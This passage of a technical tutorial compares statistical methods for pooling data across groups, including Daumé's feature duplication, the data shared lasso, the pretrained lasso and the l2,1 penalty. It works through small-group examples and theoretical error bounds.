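$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_s} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + \sigma^2/\tau^2},$$

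so $m$ corresponds to $\sigma^2/\tau^2$. Noisy outcomes and similar groups both call for a larger $m$. Gelman's multilevel model of radon uses this kind of weighting, which is why it moves the estimate for a county with two measured houses so far.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Domain Adaptation* (Finkel and Manning, 2009) applied the model to text from different sources. The coefficients for each source have a normal prior centred on a shared vector, which has a normal prior centred on zero. Maximising the resulting probability is the same as minimising the penalised loss, with each penalty inversely proportional to the variance of its prior. For example, a program looks for people's names in British and American news. The word "Nigel" appears only in the British articles, so the American model takes over its high weight. "Leeds" is normally a place, but in sports articles it is usually a football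 team, so enough sports data will override the shared value. The model also extends to trees, where newswire sources could share one set of intermediate coefficients and speech sources another. A hospital could similarly give all its blood cancers a shared part of their own.

### The blend in the two-group example

In the example with 900 people in the majority, 100 in the minority and 50 features, the two separate models have excess errors of $V_A = 0.06$ for the majority and $V_B = 1.02$ for the minority. Suppose the minority uses $c\,\hat w_2 + (1-c)\,\hat w_1$, a blend of its own estimate and the majority's. The two estimates have independent errors, and the majority's is also off by the true difference between the groups. The blend's excess error is therefore

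$$c^2 V_B + (1-c)^2 (D + V_A),$$

which is smallest at

$$c = \frac{D+V_A}{D+V_A+V_B}, \qquad \text{where it equals } \frac{(D+V_A)\,V_B}{D+V_A+V_B}.$$

| $D$ | Weight on own estimate | Blend | Pooled | Own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 35% | 0.36 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 51% | 0.52 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 67% | 0.68 | 1.68 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 80% | 0.82 | 3.31 | 1.02 |

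The blend beats the minority's own model at every value of $D$. At $D = 1$, a shared model with equal group weights does slightly better than the blend for the minority, with an error of 0.48, but it raises the majority's error from 0.07 to 0.37. With the blend, the majority keeps its own model and its error of 0.06.

If the minority had only 60 people, its own estimate would get 16% of the weight at $D = 1$, and its error would be 0.89, compared with 5.6 for its own model. With 200 people, the weight would be 76% and the error 0.25, compared with 0.34 for its own model.

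A penalty on the squared distance from the majority's vector can do better than this blend, which uses the same $c$ for all 50 coefficients. The penalty pulls the minority's estimate toward the majority's vector most strongly for the combinations of features that vary little among the 100 people, where the minority's own estimate is noisiest. With the best penalty strength, the minority's error at $D = 1$ falls to about 0.43 under a large-sample approximation.

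Both calculations assume that the analyst knows $D$. The formula for $c$ can also be written as

$$c = 1 - \frac{V_B}{D + V_A + V_B},$$

and the denominator is the expected squared distance between the two fitted vectors. That distance overstates $D$, but it is the quantity this formula needs. The analyst can plug in the observed distance, estimate $V_B$ from the noise in the outcomes, and set $c$ to zero if the result is negative. The observed distance varies from sample to sample, so the blend will be somewhat worse than in the table. A fixed weight chosen without regard to $D$ is riskier, since it can do worse than the minority's own model when the groups are far apart.

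### Fitting the model with duplicated features

An analyst needs no special software for this model. Daumé (2009), in *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, a paper first presented in 2007, copies the features before training. Each person gets one common copy and one copy for each group, and the copies for groups the person doesn't belong to are all zero. With three groups, the new features are

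$$(x, x, 0, 0), \quad (x, 0, x, 0) \quad \text{and} \quad (x, 0, 0, x)$$

for people in groups 1, 2 and 3. A linear model on these features has a coefficient vector $(w_0, v_1, v_2, v_3)$, and its prediction for someone in group 2 is $w_0 \cdot x + v_2 \cdot x$. An ordinary squared penalty on the long vector is the sum of the penalties on the shared part and the departures. The hospital's 2,000 features become 8,000, but at most half of them are nonzero for any one patient, and standard solvers can take advantage of that.

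Daumé illustrates this with a program that labels words by part of speech. "The" is a determiner everywhere, so its weight can go in the common copy. "Monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the *Wall Street Journal* and a noun in reviews of computer hardware, so its weights can go in the specific copies.

Plain duplication gives $w_0$ and every $v_s$ the same penalty strength. With two groups, the shared part is then two thirds of the average of the two group vectors. To penalise the departures $r$ times as heavily, the analyst multiplies the group-specific copies by $1/\sqrt r$ before training. Finkel and Manning proved that their Bayesian model is the same as Daumé's method when all the prior variances are equal. They then gave the departures a standard deviation of 0.1 and the shared coefficients 1, which makes the penalty on departures 100 times as strong. They tested this on finding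 names in three collections of news articles, and scored the results with F1, which combines precision and recall:

| Collection | Training words | Own data only | Pooled | Daumé's method | Separate variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUC-7 | 89,644 | 75.3 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 80.0 |
| MUC-6 | 165,082 | 83.3 | 84.3 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| CoNLL | 203,261 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.8 | 85.8 |

The gain over training on a collection's own data was largest for the smallest collection and close to zero for the largest, as the weighting formula predicts. Size may not be the only reason, because the two MUC collections are both American newswire and CoNLL is British, so each MUC collection could also borrow from more similar text. Restricting the program to the labels that occur in MUC-7 raises the pooled score for that collection to 78.8, which makes the advantage over pooling smaller. Finkel and Manning found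 no further gain from giving each collection its own variance. Their objective sums the losses over all cases, so larger collections already rely more on their own data.

Daumé's experiments used a training algorithm without a penalty, so there was no penalty ratio to adjust to move the model toward pooling. The method was the best of eight methods, or statistically tied for best, in 12 of 20 tests. In the other eight tests, the groups were sections of the Brown corpus, a collection of American English texts, and a pooled model beat it every time. On the smallest section, its error rate was 4.9%, compared with 3.1% for the pooled model and 6.6% for a model trained on that section alone. Daumé attributes these losses to the sections being very similar to the other data, so that the extra copies only add parameters. That fits the top row of the blend table, where the best weight on the minority's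 own estimate is close to zero.

### The objective of Oneto and colleagues

Oneto and colleagues train the shared model and the group models together:

$$\min_{w_0, w_1, \dots, w_k}\ \theta\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_s L_s(w_0) + (1-\theta)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_s L_s(w_s) + \rho\Big[\lambda\|w_0\|^2 + (1-\lambda)\frac{1}{k}\sum_s\|w_s - w_0\|^2\Big].$$

Besides the overall penalty strength $\rho$, this objective has two tuning parameters between 0 and 1. The first, $\theta$, sets the weight on the shared vector's own prediction error. Oneto and colleagues include it because they also want a usable shared model for cases where a decision-maker may not apply different models to different groups. The second, $\lambda$, divides the penalty between the size of the shared vector and the group vectors' departures from it. With $\theta = 0$, the shared vector is exactly $(1-\lambda)$ times the average of the group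 vectors. A larger $\theta$ moves it toward the pooled model.

The formula above is from the version of Oneto and colleagues' paper published at the AIES conference. The preprint has $\|w_s\|^2$ in place of $\|w_s - w_0\|^2$. No term would then contain both the shared vector and a group's vector, so the shared and specific problems would be uncoupled and the groups could not learn from each other. The text of both versions describes a penalty that keeps the models close together, which matches the AIES formula.

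Both versions also state that $\lambda = \theta = 1$ gives the pooled model and $\lambda = \theta = 0$ gives separate models. The first claim is correct, but the second holds only for the preprint's formula. In the conference version, $\lambda = 0$ leaves the shared vector unpenalized, so it becomes the mean of the group vectors and the groups' estimates still affect each other. That version gives separate models in the limit as $\lambda$ approaches 1 and $\rho$ grows with $\rho(1-\lambda)$ fixed.

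Every group has the same weight in this objective. Under the earlier squared-error approximation with $\theta = 0$, each group's own estimate gets a weight of $1/(1+\rho(1-\lambda))$ whatever its size. This is only a rough guide to the classification loss that Oneto and colleagues use, but nothing in the objective makes the smallest racial group in the Adult data borrow more than the largest. They chose the settings by tenfold cross-validation from 25 values of $\rho$ and 31 each of $\lambda$ and $\theta$, about 24,000 combinations. "Other" makes up 0.8% of the data, so each fold holds about 26 of its members and the validation accuracy for that group is noisy.

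### The data shared lasso

With a squared penalty, almost every departure is a little different from zero. If gene A matters only in lung cancer, the shared part still gives it a positive coefficient, and the other two cancers need negative departures to cancel it. Penalties on absolute values avoid this. The data shared lasso, which Gross and Tibshirani (2016), in *Data Shared Lasso*, and Ollier and Viallon (2015), in *Regression modeling on stratified data with the lasso*, developed independently, solves

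$$\min_{w_0, v_1, \dots, v_k}\ \frac12\sum_{s}\sum_{i \in s}\big(y_i - x_i\cdot(w_0+v_s)\big)^2 + \lambda\Big(\|w_0\|_1 + \sum_s r_s\|v_s\|_1\Big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. The penalty on $w_0$ removes features that don't help across groups, and the penalty on $v_s$ gives a group its own coefficient only where its data demand one. The ratio $r_s$ sets the price of a departure for group $s$.

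The shared value of each feature is now a median rather than a mean. For given group coefficients $w_{1j}, \dots, w_{kj}$ of feature $j$, the best shared value minimises

$$|w_{0j}| + \sum_s r_s|w_{sj} - w_{0j}|.$$

Ballout, Garcia and Viallon (2019) point out in *Sparse estimation for case-control studies with multiple subtypes of cases* that if all $r_s$ are 1, the shared coefficient is the median of the group coefficients and one extra zero. Gene A has group coefficients 0, 0.6 and 0, so its shared coefficient is the median of 0, 0, 0 and 0.6, which is zero. Lung cancer is the only group with a departure from the shared coefficient.

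Other ratios give a weighted median, in which group $s$ has $r_s$ votes and the extra zero has one. This explains the special cases:

- If the $r_s$ add up to less than 1, zero always wins and each group gets a separate lasso.
- If all the $r_s$ are very large, no group departs and the result is a pooled lasso.
- If $r_s$ is very large for one group only, the shared part equals that group's vector, and the other groups' coefficients are differences from it.

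The last case is common in epidemiology, where researchers pick a reference group and add interaction terms for the others. Ollier and Viallon showed that the number of nonzero terms depends on which group is the reference. With breast cancer as the reference, gene A has one nonzero term, the 0.6 for lung cancer. With lung cancer as the reference, it has three, the 0.6 for lung cancer and a departure of −0.6 for each of the other two groups. They proved that the data shared lasso finds the right nonzero terms under almost the same conditions as an analyst who knew the best reference group for every feature in advance.

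#### Small groups and the price of a departure

For their proof, Ollier and Viallon set $r_s$ proportional to $\sqrt{n_s/n}$. A departure stays at zero as long as the sum of feature value times prediction error over the group's cases is at most $\lambda r_s$. Noise alone typically makes this sum about $\sigma\sqrt{n_s}$. Because the threshold $\lambda r_s$ grows at the same rate, it guards against false departures equally well in groups of every size.

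The drawback is that the method can miss real differences in small groups. A true difference adds to the sum in proportion to $n_s$, so the smallest difference that the method can reliably find shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n_s}$. With a constant of proportionality of 1, the smallest difference the hospital's method can find for breast cancer is 1.3 times the smallest shared coefficient it can find. The ratio is 1.6 for lung cancer and 10 for the rare cancer. The method would miss most of the rare cancer's real differences and give its patients the shared coefficients. The data example in Ollier and Viallon's paper has eight groups of 120 cells each, so it doesn't test unequal sizes.

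The lasso pulls estimated differences toward zero, and analysts can add a step to correct this bias. The correction helps researchers who want to know how groups differ, but it also brings back some of the noise that the penalty removed, so it may not make predictions more accurate.

#### Fitting and variants

The data shared lasso can also be fit as an ordinary lasso on duplicated features, with the copy for group $s$ divided by $r_s$ to give the right penalties. Ollier and Viallon note that this also works for logistic regression and survival models, using existing packages such as glmnet. Ballout and colleagues proved that when the outcome has several categories, such as healthy and two subtypes of a disease, the symmetric version of the lasso in glmnet is a data shared lasso on the subtypes' differences from the healthy controls.

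In *High-dimensional regression over disease subgroups*, Dondelinger and Mukherjee (2016) penalise the differences between pairs of groups, $\tau_{s,s'}\|w_s - w_{s'}\|^2$, instead of using a shared vector, and add a lasso penalty to each group's coefficients. If all the pair weights $\tau_{s,s'}$ are equal, the difference penalty is equivalent to the earlier pull toward the mean, because the squared distances between all pairs add up to $k$ times the squared distances from the mean. Unequal weights let two blood cancers, for example, share more with each other than with breast cancer. Dondelinger and Mukherjee suggest setting the weights by how similar the groups' features are, but warn that groups with similar features may still have different coefficients.

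### The pretrained lasso

The pretrained lasso of Craig and colleagues estimates the shared and specific parts one after the other:

1. Fit one lasso to the data of all groups, with the penalty chosen by cross-validation. This gives an overall vector $\hat w_0$ and its support $S$.
2. Choose $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. For each group, compute the offset, which is $(1-\alpha)$ times the overall model's prediction for each person.
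3. Fit a lasso to what the offset leaves unexplained, using that group's data only. Features in $S$ have the usual penalty, and the penalty on all other features is $1/\alpha$ times as large.

For squared error, and leaving out the intercepts, the third step is

$$\min_{v}\ \frac12\big\|y_s - (1-\alpha)X_s\hat w_0 - X_s v\big\|^2 + \lambda\sum_j p_j|v_j|, \qquad p_j = \begin{cases}1 & j\in S\\ 1/\alpha & j \notin S,\end{cases}$$

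where $X_s$ holds the features of group $s$. The group's final coefficients are $(1-\alpha)\hat w_0 + v$. The offset passes on the overall model's predictions and the penalty factor passes on its choice of features. Craig and colleagues found that the method needs both, though they have not proved that these particular forms are the best ones.

At $\alpha = 1$ the offset vanishes and all features have the same penalty, so each group gets a separate lasso. At $\alpha = 0$ the offset is the full overall prediction, and the penalty on features outside $S$ is infinite. The group can still adjust the coefficients within $S$, so the result is very nearly the overall model but not exactly the same.

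The hospital's invented coefficients show why a middle value can be best. Suppose the features are independent and the first step's penalty is weak, so that its coefficients are averages weighted by the number of patients. They are 0.44 for age, −0.26 for albumin and 0.23 for gene A, and the weekday drops out. The rare cancer's true coefficients are 0.3, −0.4 and 0, and its second step must supply the difference:

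| $\alpha$ | Offset (age, albumin, gene A) | Still to learn | Sum of absolute values | Penalty factor for weekday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44, −0.26, 0.23 | −0.14, −0.14, −0.23 | 0.51 | infinite |
| 0.5 | 0.22, −0.13, 0.12 | 0.08, −0.27, −0.12 | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.3, −0.4, 0 | 0.70 | 1 |

The lasso penalty falls on the quantities still to learn, so a smaller sum makes the task easier for a group with 100 patients.

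### How the two sparse methods differ

The data shared lasso estimates the shared vector and the groups' departures from it together, so the two affect each other. The median rule keeps gene A out of the shared vector because the gene matters for only one cancer. The pretrained lasso fits the overall model before any group's own model. Gene A enters the overall vector because 39% of the patients have lung cancer, and the models for all the other cancers must then remove its effect.

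The penalty factor also makes each group's model favor the features selected by the overall model, whereas the data shared lasso doesn't link the support of $w_0$ to the supports of the departures. This link helps when the same features matter in every group with different strengths, but it hurts a small group with a feature of its own. If a gene had a coefficient of 0.6 in the rare cancer and none elsewhere, its pooled coefficient would be 0.006 and the first step would almost certainly miss it. The second step could then select it only under a larger penalty, or not at all if $\alpha = 0$. Cross-validation can raise $\alpha$ for that cancer, but the choice is noisy in such a small group.

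When a group's data contain no evidence of departures from the shared coefficients, the data shared lasso gives the group the full shared vector, but the pretrained lasso gives it only $(1-\alpha)$ times the overall vector. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a mutation that never occurs among the rare cancer's 100 patients would have half its overall coefficient in that cancer's model.

The second step needs only the overall model's coefficients, not the data behind them, so a hospital could fit a model for its own patients using coefficients published by a larger one. Craig and colleagues simulated this with an outside data set of ten groups of 100 cases, a local sample of 100 cases from one of those groups, and 500 features. Pretraining on the outside coefficients predicted nearly as well as methods that also had the outside data when the groups shared relevant features, and no worse than a lasso on the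 local sample alone when they shared none. The ten groups were the same size, so none could dominate the overall model as breast cancer does at the hospital.

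## The l2,1 penalty: choosing the same features for every group

Pulling the groups' coefficients towards a common value helps when the coefficients are similar. Sometimes the same features are relevant in every group, but their coefficients differ. Age might matter in every cancer but with a very different coefficient in each, while thousands of mutations matter in none. The l2,1 penalty selects features using the data from all groups, while each group keeps its own coefficients for the selected features.

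Let $w^j = (w_{1j}, \dots, w_{kj})$ be row $j$ of the matrix $W$, which holds the coefficients of feature $j$ in all $k$ groups. The penalty adds up the lengths of the rows:

$$\|W\|_{2,1} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \|w^j\| = \sum_{j=1}^{d}\sqrt{w_{1j}^2 + \dots + w_{kj}^2}.$$

In the hospital's table of invented coefficients, the rows for age, albumin and gene A have lengths of 0.71, 0.54 and 0.60. The row for the weekday has length zero, so the penalty is 1.85.

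Papers use several names for this penalty. Lounici, Pontil and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle Inequalities and Optimal Inference under Group Sparsity*, call it the (2,1)-norm. Obozinski, Wainwright and Jordan (2011), in *Support Union Recovery in High-Dimensional Multivariate Regression*, write $\ell_1/\ell_2$. It is also a case of the group lasso, which penalizes the coefficients of a single regression in sets. Here, the single regression stacks all the groups' cases and uses only the group-specific copies from Daumé's method, so the $k$ copies of a feature form one set. "Multi-task lasso" is a less reliable name, because *Adaptive sieving with semismooth Newton proximal augmented Lagrangian algorithm for multi-task Lasso* (2025) uses it for a different penalty, $\ell_{1,\infty}$.

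### Why whole rows become zero

Suppose a row is zero, and let $g$ be the length of the loss's gradient with respect to that row. Moving the row a small distance $\epsilon$ in the best direction lowers the loss by about $g\epsilon$. A squared penalty would add $\rho\epsilon^2$, which is less than $g\epsilon$ when $\epsilon$ is small enough, so the row would almost always move away from zero. The unsquared length adds $\rho\epsilon$. If $g \le \rho$, no small move lowers the sum of loss and penalty, so the whole row stays at exactly zero.

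The penalty pulls every nonzero row towards zero with total strength $\rho$, whatever the row's $\ell_2$ norm. The pull acts along the row, so the pull on each group's coefficient is proportional to that coefficient.

Within a nonzero row, the penalty leaves nearly every coefficient nonzero. If one group's coefficient is $a$ and another's is zero, changing the zero to a small $\epsilon$ lengthens the row by only about $\epsilon^2/(2a)$, much as a squared penalty would. The penalty also doesn't favour similar values across groups. The rows (0.5, 0.5), (0.7, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.5) all have length 0.71, so a feature can raise the risk in one group and lower it in another without increasing the penalty.

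### Comparison with the lasso and the l1/l-infinity penalty

A separate lasso for each group charges the sum of absolute coefficients, whichever rows they are in. The $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ penalty charges the largest absolute coefficient in each row. The three penalties differ in how they treat two groups that each need one coefficient of 1:

| Coefficients | Lasso per group | l2,1 | l1/l-infinity |
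|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups use the same feature | 2 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Each group uses a different feature | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The $\ell_1/\ell_\infty$ penalty encourages sharing more strongly than $\ell_{2,1}$ does. Once one group has a coefficient of 1, the others can take any value between -1 and 1 without increasing the penalty, so several groups often get coefficients of exactly the same size. Its performance also depends more on how much the groups' supports overlap, and one analysis of two tasks put the break-even point at an overlap of two thirds.

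### The fitting algorithm

The objective is the weighted loss plus the penalty:

$$\min_W \sum_s a_s L_s(w_s) + \rho\|W\|_{2,1}.$$

A standard algorithm repeats two steps until the coefficients stop changing:

1. Take a gradient step on the loss alone, $Z = W - \eta\,\nabla\big(\sum_s a_s L_s(w_s)\big)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Each group's column moves according to that group's data only.
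2. Shrink every row of the result, with $t = \eta\rho$:

$$w^j = \max\!\Big(0,\ 1 - \frac{t}{\|z^j\|}\Big)\, z^j.$$

The groups affect each other only in the second step. Its formula comes from minimising $\frac12\|w - z\|^2 + t\|w\|$ for each row. Among all rows of a given length, the closest to $z$ points in the same direction as $z$, so we only need to choose the length $r$. The expression $\frac12(r - \|z\|)^2 + tr$ is smallest at $r = \max(0, \|z\| - t)$. *Multitask Regression with Pairwise Fusion* (Li and Li, 2026) uses an accelerated version of this algorithm and adds a step that makes some groups' coefficients equal.

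### Three rows

Suppose there are a majority and a minority group, and measure every coefficient in units of its standard error, so that noise alone typically gives a value of about 1. If the features are independent, one gradient step of the right size lands on the groups' separate estimates, and one round of shrinking completes the fit. With $t = 2$:

| Row before shrinking (majority, minority) | Lasso per group | l2,1 | l1/l-infinity |
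|---|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 1.0) | (0.40, 0) | (0.55, 0.23) | (0.70, 0.70) |
| (2.4, 0.1) | (0.40, 0) | (0.40, 0.02) | (0.40, 0.10) |
| (0, 1.9) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The row (2.4, 1.0) has length 2.6, so the l2,1 penalty multiplies it by $1 - 2/2.6 = 0.23$. A lasso on the minority's data would shrink the minority's signal of 1.0 to zero, but the l2,1 penalty keeps it nonzero because the majority's data support the same feature.

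In the row (2.4, 0.1), the minority's value is probably noise, and the penalty leaves a little of it. Much more can remain when the majority's evidence is strong. A row of (10, 1.0) shrinks only to (8.0, 0.8), so if the feature is irrelevant to the minority, 80% of the noise in the minority's coefficient remains.

The row (0, 1.9) is a feature that matters only to the minority, and the l2,1 penalty drops it. A lasso with $t = 2$ drops it too, but the comparison isn't fair because the two methods admit irrelevant features at different rates when they use the same $t$. A feature with no effect in either group has a 13.5% chance of producing a row longer than 2, which the l2,1 penalty would keep. Separate lassos with a threshold of 1.81 have the same chance of keeping such a feature in at least one group. At that threshold, the lasso would keep the minority's feature with a coefficient of 0.09.

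Obozinski and colleagues propose fitting an ordinary least-squares model for each group on only the selected features, then setting small coefficients to zero. This removes the shrinkage and much of the remaining noise, but it can't restore a feature whose row the penalty has already dropped.

Thompson and Vahid (2022), in *Group selection and shrinkage*, add a penalty for each nonzero row, whatever its length. Used alone with a cut-off of 2, this penalty leaves (2.4, 1.0) unchanged and still drops (0, 1.9). It makes the objective nonconvex, so their algorithm also tries swapping selected features for unselected ones. They keep some ordinary shrinkage because it makes the fit less sensitive to noise.

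### Unequal group sizes

The weights $a_s$ determine how much each group's evidence counts towards keeping a row. Under the earlier squared-error approximation for independent features, in which $\hat w_s$ is the group's own least-squares estimate, the penalty drops feature $j$ when

$$\sqrt{\sum_s (a_s \hat w_{sj})^2} \le \frac{\rho}{2}.$$

The noise in $\hat w_{sj}$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{n_s}$. The earlier example has 900 people in the majority, 100 in the minority and a noise variance of 1. If every person counts equally, the noise terms inside the square root have standard deviations of 0.03 for the majority and 0.01 for the minority. If every group counts equally, they are 0.017 and 0.05.

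An analyst can also put both groups on the same scale by measuring each coefficient in standard errors, as in the three-row example. The objective then counts every person equally and penalises the rescaled rows:

$$\min_W \sum_s n_s L_s(w_s) + t\sum_j \sqrt{\sum_s n_s w_{sj}^2}.$$

The table compares these choices, with the penalty strength set so that a feature with no effect in either group is kept 1% of the time. The middle columns show how large a coefficient must be, ignoring noise, for the feature to be kept. The last column shows the fitted coefficients when both groups' estimates are 0.3.

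| Method | Matters only to majority | Matters only to minority | Same effect in both | Fitted (majority, minority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l2,1, equal weight per person | 0.09 | 0.78 | 0.09 | (0.22, 0.07) |
| l2,1, equal weight per group | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.18 | (0.12, 0.12) |
| l2,1, coefficients in standard errors | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | (0.20, 0.20) |
| Separate lassos | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.09 for majority, 0.28 for minority | (0.21, 0.02) |

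With equal weight per person, the majority's data almost entirely determine which features are selected. This helps the minority with shared features, which a fit to its data alone would select only if their effects were about three times as large. But a feature that matters only to the minority needs a coefficient of at least 0.78 to be selected. The penalty also shrinks the minority's coefficients more, because the minority contributes so little to the total loss.

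When each group has equal weight, noise from the 100 minority members requires a stronger penalty. The majority's model then loses features that would have been easy to find from the majority's data alone, and the majority's data help less in finding the features that the minority shares.

Measuring coefficients in standard errors helps with shared features nearly as much as weighting every person equally. For minority-only features, it is only slightly worse than a lasso, with a threshold of 0.30 compared with 0.28. Some software does this automatically. For instance, Thompson and Vahid's algorithm assumes that every column of the data has the same length, and scaling the columns of the stacked regression to equal length is the same as measuring coefficients in standard errors.

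For a feature used by only one group, the rescaled penalty has strength $t/\sqrt{n_s}$ relative to that group's average loss. *Multi-task Linear Regression without Eigenvalue Lower Bounds* (2026) also makes the penalty inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size when tasks have different amounts of data.

*Hierarchical Sparse Bayesian Multitask Learning for Disease Prediction in Pooled Microbiome Studies* (Zhu, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025) replaces the penalty with a probability model. A single yes-or-no variable includes or excludes each microbe for all 61 studies, while the microbe's coefficient can differ in size and sign between studies. The likelihood adds up over all subjects, so large studies have more influence on which microbes the model includes, as they do when every person has equal weight. In simulations, the method found the relevant features more reliably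 when the studies shared them. On the real data, it predicted disease about as well as other methods.

### Learned combinations of features

The l2,1 penalty selects from the features the analyst supplies. *Convex multi-task feature learning* (Argyriou, Evgeniou and Pontil, 2008) presents a method that also learns the features. The method rotates the original features, so that each new feature is a weighted combination of the old ones, and applies the squared l2,1 norm to the groups' coefficients on the new features. Finding the rotation and the coefficients together is a nonconvex problem, but the paper proves that it is equivalent to a convex one. The algorithm alternates between fitting each group's model with a squared penalty and updating a shared matrix that determines how heavily each combination is penalized. This could help the hospital if several blood tests all measured inflammation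 and only their combination predicted survival. The method no longer selects original features, since each combination can involve all of them. It also has little shared structure to exploit when there are few groups, because two learned features can represent any two groups' coefficients exactly, however unrelated the groups are. Neural networks with a shared layer can acquire a similar row sparsity from an ordinary squared penalty on their weights.

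### How much data shared selection can save

Suppose only 10 of the 50 features in the two-group example matter, and the analyst knows which ones. The minority's own least-squares model on those features has an excess error of $10/89$, or about 0.11, compared with 1.02 for its model on all 50. Selection alone can't do better than this, because the minority must still estimate 10 coefficients from its own 100 people. In practice, the penalty also has to find the right features.

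#### The bounds of Lounici and colleagues

Lounici and colleagues analysed $k$ groups with $n$ cases each and $d$ features, at most $s$ of which are relevant to any group. Each group has its own cases. They proved that with high probability the squared error of the l2,1 model's predictions on the training cases, averaged over groups and leaving out the noise in the outcomes, is at most

$$\frac{128\,\sigma^2}{\kappa^2}\,\frac{s}{n}\Big(1 + \frac{A\log d}{k}\Big),$$

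where $A$ is a constant above 2.5. The number $\kappa$ measures how well the data can separate relevant features from others, and equals 1 when the features are uncorrelated. For a lasso in the same uncorrelated setting, with the same $s$ relevant features in every group and large enough coefficients, they proved that the error is at least of order $\frac{s}{n}\log(dk)$.

The difference comes from the size of the largest noise that each penalty must exclude. Measured in standard errors, an irrelevant feature's row consists of $k$ independent noise values, and its squared length is about $k$. A much longer row needs several large values at once, which is rare. The longest of $d$ such rows has a squared length of at most about $(\sqrt{k} + \sqrt{2\log d})^2$, so the threshold per group falls towards 1 as $k$ grows. The lasso's threshold must exceed the largest of $dk$ single values, whose square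 is about $2\log(dk)$.

When there are fewer groups than $\log d$, the bounds favour the l2,1 penalty by a factor of order $k$. With more groups, the advantage is of order $\log(dk)$. An earlier paper by the same authors, *Taking Advantage of Sparsity in Multi-Task Learning* (2009), had $\log d/\sqrt{k}$ in place of $\log d/k$ and compared only upper bounds for the two methods. The 2010 paper also proved that, if the only assumption is that the groups share at most $s$ relevant features, no method can improve on its rate by more than a logarithmic factor.

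The constants in these bounds are too loose to compare the methods on real data. The upper bound for the l2,1 penalty is never below $128\sigma^2 s/n$, and the lower bound for the lasso is about $2\sigma^2 s\log(dk)/n$ at the smallest penalty the theorem covers. The lasso's lower bound exceeds the l2,1 upper bound only when $\log(dk)$ is greater than 64, which requires more than $10^{27}$ coefficients.

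A direct calculation gives more realistic numbers. Suppose there are 2,000 independent features, every relevant one has a strong effect in every group, and each method's threshold lets through one irrelevant row or coefficient on average. The shrinking step shortens each relevant row by $t$, which adds $t^2/k$ to the squared error per coefficient, and noise adds 1:

| Groups | Error per relevant coefficient, l2,1 | Lasso per group | Ratio |
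|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 14.4 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 6.9 | 15.2 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.1 | 17.5 | 4.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 21.8 | 8.6 |

The errors are in units of $\sigma^2/n$. With two or three groups, the l2,1 penalty has roughly half the lasso's error. Most of the lasso's error here comes from shrinkage, which a least-squares refit removes from both methods once they have found the right features. After refitting, the l2,1 penalty helps only by finding features with weaker effects that the lasso misses.

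In simulations by Li and Li with 60 tasks, 80 cases per task and 12 relevant features out of 180, the l2,1 penalty had a total squared error in the coefficients of about 33, both when all tasks had identical coefficients and when all the coefficients differed. Its error hardly changed because the penalty doesn't take advantage of coefficients being equal across tasks. Separate lassos had an error of 129 when the tasks were identical and 83 when they all differed. A pooled lasso had an error of only 1.5 when the tasks were identical, but 277 when they all differed.

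#### The sparsity-overlap function

Obozinski and colleagues asked how many cases the l2,1 penalty needs to find exactly the features that matter to at least one task. Their answer depends on the pattern of coefficients. Take the rows of the relevant features, divide each by its length, and stack them into a matrix $Z$ with $s$ rows and $k$ columns. The sparsity-overlap function is

$$\psi = \text{largest eigenvalue of } Z^\top \Sigma^{-1} Z,$$

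where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the relevant features. When all $d$ features are independent with variance 1, the l2,1 penalty succeeds with high probability if $n$ is above $2\psi\log(d-s)$ and fails if $n$ is below it. The corresponding number for separate lassos has the same form, with $\psi$ replaced by the number of relevant features in the task that has the most.

For independent features, $\psi$ lies between $s/k$ and $s$. For two tasks that share the same $s$ relevant features:

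| Pattern of coefficients | Row directions | $\psi$ |
|---|---|---|
| Identical in both tasks | all (1, 1) | $s$ |
| Same sign for three quarters of the features, opposite for the rest | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | $3s/4$ |
| Same sign for half, opposite for half | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | $s/2$ |

In the best case, the penalty needs $1/k$ as many observations as the lasso, but it saves none when the tasks are identical. The difference arises because the penalty shrinks the relevant rows toward zero, which leaves part of each relevant feature's effect unexplained. An irrelevant feature that correlates with the relevant ones can pick up this remainder. The remainders add up in every task at once if all the rows point the same way, but partly cancel if the directions vary.

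The hospital's three relevant features give $\psi \approx 2.34$. The lasso's corresponding value is 3 because all three features matter in lung cancer. With 2,000 independent features, the l2,1 penalty would need about 36 patients per cancer and the lasso about 46. These thresholds are asymptotic, so they are rough guides for samples this small. Obozinski and colleagues simulated two tasks with 2,048 features, 22 of them relevant. As they varied the coefficients from the best case to identical tasks, the sample size needed for a 50% success rate roughly followed the theory.

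If the relevant features are uncorrelated, the l2,1 penalty never needs more cases than the lasso, but it can need more if they are correlated. Suppose two tasks each have one relevant feature, a different one for each task, and the two features have a correlation of −0.9. The formula then gives $\psi = 10$ for the l2,1 penalty, while the formula that Obozinski and colleagues use for separate lassos gives about 5.3. By their comparison, the shared penalty therefore needs nearly twice as many cases. They consider such situations untypical.

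#### Do the results apply to groups of people?

Obozinski and colleagues assume that every task has the same inputs, like several outcomes measured on the same patients. Groups of people have different members, so chance correlations between features differ from group to group and the remainders no longer add up across groups, which improves the result. Repeating their argument heuristically with separate patients replaces $\psi$ by the largest column sum of squares of $Z$, which is $s/2$ rather than $s$ for two identical groups and about 1.64 rather than 2.34 for the hospital. This agrees with the bound of Lounici and colleagues, where the saving doesn't depend on the pattern of signs.

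Both papers assume that every task has the same number of cases, which is a bigger problem here. Lounici and colleagues bound the error averaged over groups, so with three groups, one group could have three times the average error without violating the bound.

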